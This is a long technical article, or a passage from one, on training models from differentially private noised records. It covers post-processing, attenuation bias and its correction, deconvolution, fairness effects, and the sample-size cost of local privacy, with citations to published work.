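Many datasets consist of features and a label for the model to predict. If a hospital adds noise to 14 measurements but leaves the readmission label unchanged, the guarantee covers only the measurements. Formally, neighbouring datasets now differ in one person's features and have identical labels. If two datasets differ in a label, anyone who sees the table can tell them apart with certainty.

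A raw label can also reveal something about the features. If the label records that a patient returned with kidney failure, a reader can infer that the patient's kidney test results were probably poor, however much noise the hospital added to them. A feature-only guarantee limits how much the noisy features add to what the label already reveals.

To protect the whole record, the hospital can also randomize the label and add the two ε values. If a total ε of 1 is split evenly, the features and the label each get 0.5. Under randomized response, a yes-or-no label would then be correct about 62% of the time.

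Leaving labels unprotected is reasonable if they are already public. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lenders that sort borrowers into published risk tiers while the borrowers' transaction histories stay private. Other researchers have studied the reverse case, in which only the labels are sensitive.

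At each training step, Rao and colleagues run the raw images through the network and randomize the predicted probabilities instead of adding noise to the images. They then use the randomized probabilities and the true labels to calculate the error and update the parameters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they report 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD and 92.35% for their own model without privacy. DP-SGD also protects the labels, so the two methods do not offer the same protection at the same ε.

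Their privacy proof also has a gap. They argue that the parameter update is only post-processing, because it uses the randomized predictions and not the private images. But the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the layer's inputs, which in the first layer are the pixels of the raw image. The update therefore depends on the private image directly as well as through the randomized prediction, so the theorem's condition fails. The stated ε might still be provable another way. Until someone proves it, the accuracy figures are weak evidence about how little accuracy is lost under a feature-only guarantee.

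Input perturbation avoids this difficulty. If someone adds noise to the pixels once and discards the originals, every gradient contains only noisy pixels.

### Seeds, partial noise and new patients

Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Researchers often publish their seeds so that others can reproduce their results. If a hospital generated its noise from a published seed, anyone with the code could regenerate the noise and subtract it from every record. This breaks the requirement that anything done after the release be independent of the randomness in M. The seed for the noise has to be unpredictable, and the hospital should destroy it after use.

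The theorem also applies only to what is computed from an output that already has the DP guarantee. Some methods add less noise to each record and prove DP only for the final model. People can then use that model in any way without weakening its guarantee, but they cannot treat the lightly noised records as safe.

The guarantee also does not cover data that people enter into the model later. If a doctor enters a new patient's true measurements to get a prediction, whoever runs the model sees them in full, because those measurements were never part of the noisy table.

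### Private results can still be useless or unwelcome

Post-processing preserves privacy whether or not the result is useful. For example, a function that ignores the noisy table and always returns "no" is perfectly private. f can rearrange or discard the information in the table, but it cannot add information about the original records, so no model can recover a pattern that the noise has completely hidden.

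Common measures of accuracy can conceal this. Kifer and Lin imagine a survey that asks people whether they have attempted a crime in the past six months, when the surveyor believes that 75% have. In one design, each person lies with probability 1/3. In another, everyone answers "yes". The surveyor expects 33% of answers to be wrong in the first design and 25% in the second, so minimizing wrong answers means choosing the design that reveals nothing. Anyone who has the first design's answers could produce the second's by changing them all to "yes". A model trained on very noisy records can look good for the same reason. If 75% of patients are not readmitted, a model that predicts "not readmitted" for everyone is right 75% of the time.

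The theorem also does not prevent inferences about a person that would hold without their record, such as an insurer's conclusions about a smoker's cancer risk. Dwork and Roth acknowledge that the smoker might pay higher premiums or decide to quit as a result.

### Privacy definitions that lack the property

Many definitions of privacy lack the post-processing property, though it might seem too obvious to need a proof. Kifer and Lin proposed it as an axiom in *Towards an axiomatization of statistical privacy and utility* (2010). They treat a privacy definition as a list of procedures that people have agreed to trust. To be consistent, a list that includes a procedure that publishes the populations of New York and New Jersey should also include one that publishes only their sum.

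They found that most of the definitions in the literature were inconsistent by this standard. One was k-anonymity, which requires every record in a table to share its identifying details, such as age and zip code, with at least k − 1 others. Replacing each person's identifying details in a k-anonymous table with a random number can only reduce the risk, but it makes every row unique, so the table is no longer k-anonymous. A similar problem arises in machine learning. *A Framework for Extracting Semantic Guarantees from Privacy* (2012) considers a procedure that makes a table k-anonymous, fits a statistical model to it and publishes the model's parameters. The definition does not cover the parameters because they are not a k-anonymous table.

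Probabilistic differential privacy fails in a less obvious way. It requires the ε-DP inequality to hold except on a set of bad outputs, whose total probability is at most δ. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* notes that people sometimes explain the δ of ordinary (ε, δ)-DP in this way, although it is a different definition. Kifer and Lin, who credit the observation to Ilya Mironov, show the difference with a procedure that has four possible outputs. Its probabilities under two neighbouring datasets are:

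| Output | Dataset 0 | Dataset 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 79% |
| B | 10% | 20% |
| C | 1% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 1% |

If e^ε = 2, no output may be more than twice as likely under one dataset as under the other. Outputs A and B meet that limit. C and D exceed it because each is possible under only one dataset, but they occur at most 1% of the time. The procedure therefore satisfies probabilistic DP with δ = 0.01.

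Now suppose an analyst records both B and D as E. The probability of E is 10% under dataset 0 and 21% under dataset 1. The ratio is 2.1, so E is a bad output. The required δ rises from 0.01 to 0.21, the probability of E under dataset 1, even though the analyst never saw the data and only discarded information.

Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP still holds after the same change. It requires the 21% to be at most 2 × 10% + 1%, which is exactly 21%. Merging outputs cannot break the guarantee, because it allows the extra δ for each set of outputs and does not depend on sorting individual outputs into good and bad ones. Any procedure that satisfies probabilistic DP also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with the same ε and δ, so a data holder who has proved probabilistic DP can state the (ε, δ)-DP guarantee and keep the protection of the theorem.

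An attacker learns less from the merged output E than from B and D as separate outputs, so nobody in this example has lost any privacy. Only the stated guarantee changed, because it depended on how the procedure happened to label its outputs. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares failures of this kind to surprise billing. Räisä and colleagues go further and argue that if an attacker can weaken a guarantee by processing the output, the guarantee was never real. They found the same defect in a 2022 definition that includes probabilistic DP as a special case and lets ε depend on the data. People might use that definition when they lower the noise until a model is accurate enough.

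The first version of concentrated differential privacy, by Dwork and Rothblum, also lacked the property. It limited how far the privacy loss could deviate from its average, and processing the output can shift that average. Bun and Steinke redefined it in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Processing the outputs never increases this divergence, so the new version has the property.

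*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024), which also treats post-processing as an axiom, rules out measuring privacy with Wasserstein distances. These measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Multiplying every output by 10 makes the distance ten times as large, although the multiplication reveals nothing new.

A privacy definition can be closed under post-processing and still be weak. Kifer and Lin note that a definition that accepts every procedure, including one that publishes the raw data, satisfies their axioms. *Differential privacy from axioms* (Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, 2025) gives four requirements that lead to differential privacy without including post-processing. Reordering or relabelling the records before the analysis must not reduce privacy, and a private procedure must never reveal almost the whole dataset. The privacy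 loss from several analyses must grow more slowly than their number, and using k times as many records must allow a k-fold reduction in the loss. Any measure of privacy that meets all four requirements is equivalent to (ε, δ)-DP, apart from the amount of data needed. If a procedure that is private by such a measure uses n records, then given the best composition rule known, some differentially private procedure can do the same statistical task with roughly n² records, or about a million for a study of 1,000 people.

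## What a model learns from noised records

A model trained on noisy records fits those records, which differ from the true ones in systematic ways. Noise in a feature, for example, makes its relationship with the outcome look weaker than it is. Collecting more records does not solve this, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can correct for it, but the corrected results are less stable.

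### Why slopes shrink

Suppose an outcome y depends on a feature x through a straight line with slope β, plus errors unrelated to x. Least squares, the standard way to fit the line, divides the covariance of x and y (how much they vary together) by the variance of x. Now replace x with x + u, where u is privacy noise. The noise is unrelated to the outcome, so the covariance stays the same. But the variance grows by the variance of the noise, so with many records the estimated slope tends to

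β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

A feature whose values spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. Its sensitivity is 2, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 2 and a variance of 2 × 2² = 8. If the true slope is 1, the slope estimated from the noised feature tends to 0.333 / 8.333 = 0.04. At ε = 5 it tends to 0.51, and at ε = 10 to 0.81.

Adding noise to a predictor biases its estimated slope toward zero. Statisticians call this attenuation and have long dealt with it in data from imprecise instruments. The bias occurs even when the noise is as likely to raise a value as to lower it. Gong (2020), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, traces it to the fact that a slope is a ratio. Noise that would cancel out in a sum is squared in the denominator, which makes the denominator larger and the slope smaller.

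The intercept changes too, because the fitted line still passes through the average of the data. In Gong's simulation, the true slope is 4, the true intercept is −5 and x averages 10. With Laplace noise of scale 4, the formulas give a slope of about 0.95 and an intercept of about 25 in large samples. In Gong's simulated samples of ten pairs, 95% confidence regions computed without accounting for the noise rarely contained the true values.

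Noise added to a numerical outcome does less harm, because it makes the slope less precise but leaves it right on average. Randomizing yes-or-no labels does shrink slopes. It multiplies them by 2p − 1, where p is the share of labels that are still true, and this factor is 0.46 at ε = 1. But it does not change which answer is more likely. If most patients of a certain kind are readmitted, most of their randomized labels will also be "yes", given enough patients.

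Correlated features make the shrinkage worse. According to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), the formula then uses only the part of x's variance that the other features cannot predict, and the other features' coefficients also become biased. Adding noise only to sensitive fields can therefore make the other fields look important. Suppose blood pressure and age each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the outcome depends only on blood pressure, with a slope of 1. If a hospital adds noise with a variance of 1 to blood pressure and leaves age unchanged, then in a model with both features the coefficient on blood pressure falls from 1 to 0.26, and the coefficient on age rises from 0 to 0.59.

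### Noise acts as a ridge penalty

For a linear model with coefficients b, the average squared error on a noisy record, taken over all the values the noise could have had, is

(y − b·x)² + σ² × ‖b‖²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise on each feature and ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The first term is the error on the true record. The second is the penalty used in ridge regression, a method that discourages large coefficients by adding a multiple of ‖b‖² to the error. Fitting a linear model to noisy features is therefore equivalent, on average, to ridge regression on the true features with a penalty equal to the noise variance.

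A moderate ridge penalty often improves predictions by reducing overfitting, and some developers add noise to training data to get this benefit. They can choose the amount of noise that works best and draw fresh noise on every pass through the data. But with input perturbation, ε determines the amount, and each record has one fixed noise value that the model can overfit. In the example with a slope of 0.04, the penalty is 8, or 24 times the variance of the feature. For the 14-feature records clipped to length 1, with a noise variance of about 199, each slope would shrink to less than 1/2,000 of its true value if the features were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

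More flexible models instead learn a blurred version of the data, because the best prediction for a noisy record is an average over all the true records that could have produced it. For the earlier feature between −1 and 1, with Laplace noise at ε = 1, suppose that everyone with a true value above 0.5 has a disease and nobody else does. Only 35% of people with a noisy value of 1 or more have the disease, and the share is smaller at lower noisy values. Even with unlimited noisy records, a model that gives the likelier answer for each one would predict that nobody is ill, and would be right for 75% of people. If the disease began at 0 instead, so that half of the people had it, the model would switch from "no" to "yes" at exactly the right value, but its confidence would never exceed 62%.

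Shrinkage does not always need correcting. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) points out that the smaller slope is by definition the best linear predictor when the inputs at prediction time are noisy too. If new patients' phones send in noisy measurements, the hospital should keep the slope of 0.04, because most of the variation in those measurements is noise. But if a doctor enters true measurements, the same slope predicts a difference of 0.08 between a patient at −1 and a patient at 1, when the true difference is 2.

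### Subtracting the noise

In the one-feature example, the noisy values have a variance of 8.33. Subtracting the known noise variance of 8 leaves 0.33, the variance of the true values, and dividing the covariance by 0.33 gives the correct slope of 1. With several features, the analyst subtracts the noise variance from each diagonal entry of the features' covariance matrix:

corrected coefficients = (C − σ²I)⁻¹ × c.

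Here C is the covariance matrix of the noisy features, I is the identity matrix, and c is the vector of covariances between each noisy feature and the outcome. The correction uses only the noisy records and the published noise variance, so by the post-processing property of differential privacy it causes no additional privacy loss.

In ordinary studies, researchers rarely know their errors this precisely. *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution* (2018) notes that the standard corrections need the variance of the measurement error, which researchers often have to estimate from additional data. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) observes that privacy noise is one of the few cases in which the exact distribution is known. Older methods of protecting data did not offer this advantage. Gong gives the example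 of agencies that swapped values between records and kept the swap rates secret, so analysts could not correct for the swapping.

*Tweedie Calculus* (2026) tests a more general correction on US Census housing counts, using made-up outcomes and 1,000 draws of privacy noise in each of 62 counties. The correction reduced the median absolute bias of the slopes from 0.0379 to 0.0001. The corrected slopes varied more between draws in every county, and in four counties the added variation slightly outweighed the reduction in bias. The noise was added to counts for whole census blocks, which are much easier to protect than personal records.

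The correction can also depend on the exact distribution of the noise. The Census noise takes only whole-number values, and when *Tweedie Calculus* treated it as Gaussian noise with the same variance, some corrected estimates were badly distorted. Gong proves more generally that a Bayesian analyst can be sure of the right answer to every question only by using the true noise distribution.

### When the correction breaks down

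The noise variance is known exactly, but the variance of the noisy values must be estimated from the data. In the one-feature example with 1,000 records, that estimate is typically off by about 0.6, while subtracting the noise variance should leave only 0.33. More than a quarter of the time, the corrected variance is negative, which gives the slope the wrong sign. If the corrected variance is 0.01, the slope is about 33 times too large.

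With several features, the corrected matrix has to be positive definite, meaning that every weighted combination of the features has a variance above zero. Correlated features make this hard. Suppose two features, each between −1 and 1, have a correlation of 0.8. They mostly rise and fall together, so the true variance is only 0.07 in the direction in which they differ. Protecting both at a total ε of 1 raises the noise variance to 32 in every direction, and a small error in estimating the sum of the true and noise variances can make the corrected variance negative. The fitting problem then has no solution, because ever larger coefficients in that direction keep lowering the corrected error.

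Analysts can limit the size of the coefficients or add a ridge penalty to the corrected matrix, but both bring back some of the shrinkage. *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data* (2021) instead assumes that a few underlying factors explain most of the variation in the true features, so the analyst can ignore the directions that are almost entirely noise.

Gong recommends a method that avoids subtraction. For each possible slope, the analyst calculates how probable the noisy data would be, averaging over all the true datasets that could have produced them. In Gong's simulation with ten pairs, most of the method's 95% confidence regions contained the true values, although they were larger than those from the original data. The averaging can take a lot of computation because there are so many possible true datasets.

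A Bayesian version uses approximate Bayesian computation, which tries parameter values and keeps those whose simulated data resemble the real data. The results are usually approximate because someone has to choose how close the match must be. With privacy noise, the noise distribution determines how close the match should be, so the method gives exact results.

### Recovering a whole distribution

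Sometimes the analyst wants the whole distribution of the true values, as Agrawal and Srikant did for their decision trees. Recovering it from noisy values is called deconvolution. How hard this is depends on the shape of the noise as well as its size.

Any distribution can be described as a sum of waves, with slow waves for its broad outline and fast ones for fine detail. Adding noise weakens each wave by a factor that depends only on the wave's frequency t and the noise distribution. The factor is 1 / (1 + b²t²) for Laplace noise of scale b, and e^(−σ²t²/2) for Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Deconvolution restores each wave by dividing it by this factor, which magnifies the random error by the same amount.

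Laplace noise of scale 2 has a variance of 8. On a feature between −1 and 1, it weakens a wave that rises and falls once across the range (an angular frequency of π) by a factor of about 40. Gaussian noise of the same variance weakens that wave by a factor of about 10^17, so no realistic number of records could restore it.

With a million records, the random error in each wave is about a thousandth of the wave's largest possible strength. Correcting for Laplace noise magnifies this error, but it stays below that maximum for wavelengths as short as 0.4, a fifth of the feature's range. Under Gaussian noise, the shortest such wavelength is 4.8, more than twice the range. A trillion records would lower it only to 3.4, because Gaussian noise weakens shorter waves so sharply that the highest recoverable frequency grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of records. Averages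 and variances do not have this problem, since correcting them takes only subtraction under either kind of noise.

A collector can also learn a distribution privately without adding noise to the values. According to *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates*, deconvolution, which recovers the distribution from noised values, is harder than private estimation has to be. People could, for example, use randomized response to report which of ten ranges their value falls into, and the collector could then directly correct the share reported for each range.

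### Generating new data from noisy data

A generative model learns a distribution so that it can produce new examples, such as images. If it trains on noisy images in the usual way, it learns to produce noisy images. In *Training Generative Models from Privatized Data via Entropic Optimal Transport*, Reshetova, Chen and Özgür (2023) changed the training objective so that the model learns the distribution of the clean images instead. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a network called the generator turns random numbers into artificial examples.

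Their algorithm matches the generator's examples with the noisy records and penalizes each match according to how unlikely the privacy noise would be to turn that example into that record. Another term, called entropic regularization, raises the penalty if each example is tied too closely to particular records. With the right weight on this term, the total penalty is lowest when the generated examples would, after the same privacy noise, have the same distribution as the noisy records. For Laplace and Gaussian noise, this happens only if the generated examples have the true distribution. The method is therefore a form of deconvolution, and it recovers the distribution but not anyone's original record.

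Reshetova and colleagues prove that the excess cost falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. This rate describes how quickly the generated examples approach the true ones after noise has been added to both. Two very different distributions can look almost the same after noise is added, so the result is consistent with the slow progress of deconvolution under Gaussian noise. For Laplace noise, their bound grows exponentially with ε and is far too large to be informative at the values they used for images.

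In a test on 400,000 points from a half circle, with a stated ε of 5, the noise completely hid the shape. The new objective recovered it, while ordinary training reproduced the blurred cloud. The true ε was somewhat higher than 5 because the researchers set the sensitivity too low. They give the L2 sensitivity as √2, but the ends of a half circle of radius 1 are 2 apart. For Laplace noise, the correct sensitivity raises ε to about 6.

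Training on images required much weaker privacy. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, the model produced recognizable digits at an ε of 25 to 35 after the researchers clipped the images to reduce the noise. At smaller values, the digits were noisy or eroded. At ε = 25, the definition allows one person's image to make an outcome 70 billion times as likely, which is almost no formal protection. Two denoising programs failed to restore individual images at ε = 35 with Gaussian noise and ε = 196 with Laplace noise, but a stronger attack might succeed.

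Diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, can also learn from noisy images. *How much is a noisy image worth?* (2024) measures how many noisy images it takes to replace a clean one in CIFAR-10. A model trained on 90% of the clean images did better than one trained on 30% clean images and 70% noisy ones. The noisy 70% therefore helped less than another 60% of clean images would have, so each noisy image was worth less than 0.86 of a clean one. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.2, far too little for a useful ε, and every comparison included at least 10% clean images. A hospital that receives only noisy records would have to get clean ones from public data or volunteers.

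### Classifiers built for noisy records

In *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging*, Qin and Bai (2026) improve classifiers by asking some participants to test them instead of sending in noisy records. One test uses a diabetes dataset with 2,768 records and eight health measurements. In each run, 414 people send in noisy measurements and labels, and the server trains 30 weak classifiers, each on a random sample of 60 of these records. Another 1,800 people each receive one classifier, run it on their own true record, and use randomized response to report whether it was right.

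One yes-or-no answer needs much less noise than eight measurements and a label. At ε = 1, the server can estimate each classifier's accuracy from 60 answers with a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. If the estimate is below 50%, the server reverses the classifier's predictions, which turns 20% accuracy into 80%. It then averages the classifiers with an estimated accuracy above 70%, giving more weight to those with higher estimates.

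The evaluation uses true records, but everyone still has a guarantee of ε because each person contributes either a noisy record or an answer about a classifier, never both.

Qin and Bai also tested the method on 4,653 employment records, predicting who would leave a company. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of a single classifier trained on noisy records from all participants.

| ε | Diabetes, single classifier | Diabetes, reversal and averaging | Employees, single classifier | Employees, reversal and averaging |
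|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.2% | 56.6% | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 65.5% | 56.4% | 65.6% |
| 1 | 58.4% | 65.7% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| 1000 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 70.5% | 70.3% |

The gains at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 look large, but accuracy then stays near 66% until almost no noise is left. On the diabetes data at ε = 5, four methods have the same error rate, 34.31%. This would happen if about 34% of the people had the rarer label and every method predicted the more common one for everybody, as in the example of the disease that begins at 0.5. Qin and Bai do not report how common each label is. If this explanation is right, the method mostly identified the more common label, and the models learned little about who has diabetes until ε was well above 10.

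The simulations give better evidence for reversing a classifier's predictions. With strong noise, the error rate of one type of classifier ranged from 10% to 90% instead of staying near 50%. Some of these classifiers had learned the right pattern with the wrong sign, which reversal can repair. The simulations also suggest using more people's records to evaluate classifiers than to train them, because extra training records helped little when the noise was strong.

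### Unequal effects on groups

Input noise can affect the accuracy of predictions for one group of people more than another. Nichani and colleagues studied this with two groups, each with its own classifier and two equally common classes. They measured how easily the best possible classifier can separate a group's classes, using a quantity called Chernoff information. If both classes follow bell curves with the same variance s², their averages are a distance d apart, and the added noise has variance η², it equals

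d² / (8 × (s² + η²)).

A larger value means fewer errors. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' values.

Suppose the class averages are farther apart in group A than in group B. Let r be B's distance divided by A's, and v be B's variance divided by A's. Nichani and colleagues prove that the gap can behave in three ways as the noise grows:

- If v is between r² and r, the gap widens to a peak and then slowly narrows.
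- If v is below r², the gap falls quickly to zero and later reopens slightly.
- In all other cases, the gap never widens.

They illustrate each with an example. The table shows the lowest error rates any classifier could achieve in those examples, without noise and with noise of variance 1. These rates are calculated from the examples' parameters.

| Example | Group A, no noise | Group B, no noise | Group A, with noise | Group B, with noise |
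|---|---|---|---|---|
| v between r² and r | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 7.4% |
| v below r² | 18% | below 0.001% | 19% | 12% |
| v above r | 0.06% | 20% | 1.8% | 33% |

In the top row, the points within each of group B's classes are tightly packed, but the classes are close together, so a little noise makes them overlap. The points within each of group A's classes are more spread out, but the classes are much farther apart, so the same noise hardly affects them.

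Nichani and colleagues say that privacy can help fairness in the other two cases, but the error rates are less encouraging. In the middle row, both groups reach an error rate of 20% at a noise variance of about 2. Group A's error rate has not improved, and group B has lost its almost perfect accuracy. In the bottom row, the difference between the groups' error rates grows from 20 to 32 percentage points, even though the gap in Chernoff information shrinks by more than half. The gap shrinks because Chernoff information reflects the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's, which falls from more than 300 to about 18. They acknowledge that common fairness measures use differences instead of ratios.

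On real data, the effects were mostly small. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income from six numerical features, the gap between men and women was small and stayed nearly flat as the noise increased. In a survey of US high-school students, where the task was to predict maths scores, the gap between white or Asian students and students from under-represented minorities was larger but also hardly changed. The gap narrowed steadily on MNIST, where the researchers reduced each image to two numbers and treated the digits 3 and 4 as one group and 7 and 9 as the other.

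The error rates in the table apply when new records carry the same noise as the training records. In all three examples, the best dividing line is midway between the class averages, with or without noise. For both groups, a classifier that learned this line from enough noisy records would be as accurate on true measurements as one trained on clean data.

Nichani and colleagues also vary the noise variance without fixing ε, and a variance of 1 is very little noise for these examples. If a hospital clipped the values in the top row to a range of 25, Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5 would need a standard deviation of about 175. With that much noise, the error rates would be about 48% for group A and nearly 50% for group B. They would be almost equal because the predictions for both groups would be close to guesses.

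## How many more records are needed when each one is noised

Suppose a research team wants the average of many patients' records, each clipped to length 1, under differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5. The team can tolerate privacy noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each feature of that average. It needs 1,940 records if a trusted holder adds the noise, but about 3.8 million if every patient adds noise to their own record.

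Replacing one record moves the average of n records by at most 2/n, so a trusted holder can add Gaussian noise to the average once, with a standard deviation of 19.4/n. With 1,940 records, that is 0.01. A patient who adds noise to their own record needs a standard deviation of 19.4 on every feature. When the team averages n of these noisy records, positive and negative errors partly cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to √n instead of n. Dividing the sum by n leaves noise with a standard deviation of 19.4/√n, which falls to 0.01 only when n reaches 1,940², or about 3.76 million records.

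The local model therefore needs the square of the central model's number, and the gap widens as the team asks for more precision.

| Noise on each feature of the average | Records needed by a trusted holder | Records needed if each one is noised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 194 | 38,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,940 | 3.8 million |
| 0.001 | 19,400 | 380 million |

An average also has sampling error, because the patients in a study differ from the wider population. That error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The trusted holder's noise shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, so in a large enough study it adds almost no error. The error from noise on individual records shrinks only as fast as the sampling error, so it never becomes negligible by comparison. For records with 14 equally variable features, the team would need about 5,300 times as many records as it would without privacy, whatever precision it wants.

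### Better noise narrows the gap

The figure of 3.8 million records is partly due to the classical Gaussian formula, which adds more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang's exact condition lowers the noise on each feature from 19.4 to 14.1, which reduces the number of records needed to 2 million. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) describes a method that needs far fewer.

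Their method is a version of randomized response for records with many numbers. A record of length 1 can be pictured as an arrow from the centre of a large sphere. The plane through the centre at right angles to the arrow cuts the sphere in half. With probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), the patient's phone reports a random point on the half that the arrow points to, and otherwise it reports a random point on the other half. (If the record is shorter than 1, the phone first replaces it with an arrow of length 1 in the same or the opposite direction, chosen at random with probabilities that make the average equal the original record.) Any point on the sphere is at most e^ε times as likely under one record as under another, so the method satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0.

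The radius of the sphere makes the reports correct on average. For 14 features and ε = 0.5, the radius is 18.8, which amounts to noise of about 5 on each feature. The following table gives the number of records needed to bring the noise in the average down to 0.01, calculated for 14 features.

| Local method | Noise on each feature of a record | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 21.2 | 4.5 million |
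| Gaussian noise, classical formula | 19.4 | 3.8 million |
| Gaussian noise, exact condition | 14.1 | 2 million |
| Random point on half a sphere | 5.0 | 250,000 |

With 1,400 features, Laplace noise would need about 450 million records, while the half-sphere method would need about 260,000. Duchi and colleagues also tested a similar method on drug-use data, to estimate the proportion of people who used each drug. Its mean squared error was about a fifth of that with Laplace noise. Since that error is inversely proportional to the number of records, a survey using Laplace noise would need about five times as many people for the same accuracy.

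*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (2013), by the same researchers, had shown that randomized response is optimal for histograms apart from a constant factor. But when there are many categories, the number of people needed depends heavily on which form of randomized response is used. For example, if people report which of 1,000 towns they live in, with ε = 1, each person could name one town and tell the truth with the probability that ε allows. The answer would then be far more likely to be false than true. Alternatively, each person could answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each town, and randomize every answer with an ε of 0.5. The total ε is still 1, because moving from one town to another changes only two of the true answers. For a small town, the first method needs about 86 times as many people as the second for the same precision.

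### Why no local method can match a trusted holder

Even with better noise, noising each record gives much less accurate results than having a trusted holder noise only the total. Suppose a million people each know whether they have a certain disease, and a health agency wants the total with ε = 0.5. A trusted holder can publish the count with Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 people. If each person uses randomized response instead, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2,000 people. For a population of 100 million, the trusted holder's noise is still 2.8, but the error from randomized response rises to about 20,000.

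Beimel, Nissim and Omri proved in *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011, first presented in 2008) that when ε is at most 1, every local method with a single round of reports has an error at least on the order of √n/ε in a count of n people.

The proof compares two populations that an accurate count would distinguish. In the first, nobody has the disease. In the second, each of the million people has it with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so there are about 1,000 cases. With ε = 0.5, someone with the disease is at most 1.65 times as likely to send any given report as someone without it. Because each person in the second population has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the disease, any given report from that person is at most 0.065% more likely than it would be in the first population.

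Across a million reports, these tiny differences partly cancel, because some reports point towards one population and some towards the other. The combined evidence therefore grows only in proportion to √n. *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) proves that randomized response is exactly optimal when each person holds one yes-or-no answer. Even with randomized response, the best possible guess about which population the reports came from would be right only about 60% of the time. No local method can therefore reliably count the cases to within 400 people, since such a method could easily distinguish 0 cases from 1,000.

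Chan, Shi and Song (2012) proved in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation* that the error stays on the order of √n however many times people are asked, even when a small δ is allowed. Beimel and colleagues could only partly rule out an improvement from repeated asking, because their bound weakens roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

All of these proofs assume that the collector sees each person's report separately, so shuffling the reports or summing them under encryption can get around the limit.

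### What a noisy record is worth

Duchi and colleagues measure the loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of ordinary records that would be as informative as n private reports. For ε up to 23/35, or about 0.66, they prove that this size is at most 4ε²n when the task is to tell two populations apart. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many records.

The factor of 4 makes the bound loose. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals n, so it shows no loss, but a randomized yes-or-no answer at that ε provides about 6% as much information as a truthful one when the population is evenly split. At ε = 0.1, the bound is 4% and the actual figure is 0.25%. The bound is useful for predicting how the loss changes with ε, but it is a poor guide to how many people a survey should recruit.

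When the team wants the average of d features, the effective sample size falls to about ε²n/d. Duchi and colleagues prove this for ε up to 1 and a single round of reports, again leaving out constant factors. The number of features matters because differential privacy limits how much a report can depend on the whole record, so a report that reveals more about blood pressure has to reveal less about everything else. For 14 features and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 56 times as many records as the team would need without privacy, but the half-sphere method needs about 350 times as many.

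The gap between the upper and lower bounds in that paper grows above ε = 1, reaching a factor of about 22,000 at ε = 5. John Duchi and Ryan Rogers resolved this gap for averages in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (2019). They showed that once ε is above 1, the increase in the number of records needed is proportional to d/ε instead of d/ε². Their result also holds for methods with any number of rounds.

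Some tasks need even more records than these formulas suggest. One is averaging values that have no natural maximum, such as salaries. If the team knows only that the variance is at most 1, in suitable units, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n without privacy, but only in proportion to 1/(ε√n) in the local model. The team has to clip the salaries, and raising the limit distorts the average less but requires more noise. Ignoring constants, a typical error of 0.01 takes 10,000 records without privacy and 400 million in the local model at ε = 0.5.

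Estimating the median avoids much of this increase in records, provided that the median lies in a known range. In the procedure that Duchi and colleagues recommend, the collector starts with a guess and contacts people one at a time. Each person uses randomized response to say whether their salary is above or below the current guess, and the collector moves the guess slightly in that direction, so an extreme salary has no more influence than any other. The procedure doesn't work on records that people noised and sent in beforehand, because the collector needs each answer before asking the next person.

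Finding a few important features among many also takes far more records when each one is noised. Suppose at most one of d measurements has a nonzero average, and the team wants to estimate all the averages. Without privacy, the number of records needed grows with the logarithm of d, so going from 100 measurements to 10,000 roughly doubles it. With one round of private reports, the number grows at least in proportion to d × log(2d), so the same change multiplies it by almost 200, and the task is impossible once there are more measurements than people.

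### Questions that nobody planned for

Releasing noisy records lets analysts decide later what to ask, but a single release cannot answer every question well. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2006 that this limit applies even when a trusted data holder prepares the release.

Suppose each record contains d yes-or-no fields, and an analyst picks some of these fields and asks how many people have an odd number of "yes" answers among them. If the data holder knows the question in advance, it can add a little noise to the true count and answer to within a few people. Dwork and colleagues considered a larger family of questions, in which the chosen fields can differ from one person to the next. They showed that a single ε-DP release can answer most of these questions with any useful accuracy only if the number of records grows exponentially with d. With too few records, the release looks almost the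 same whether the true count is zero or includes everyone.

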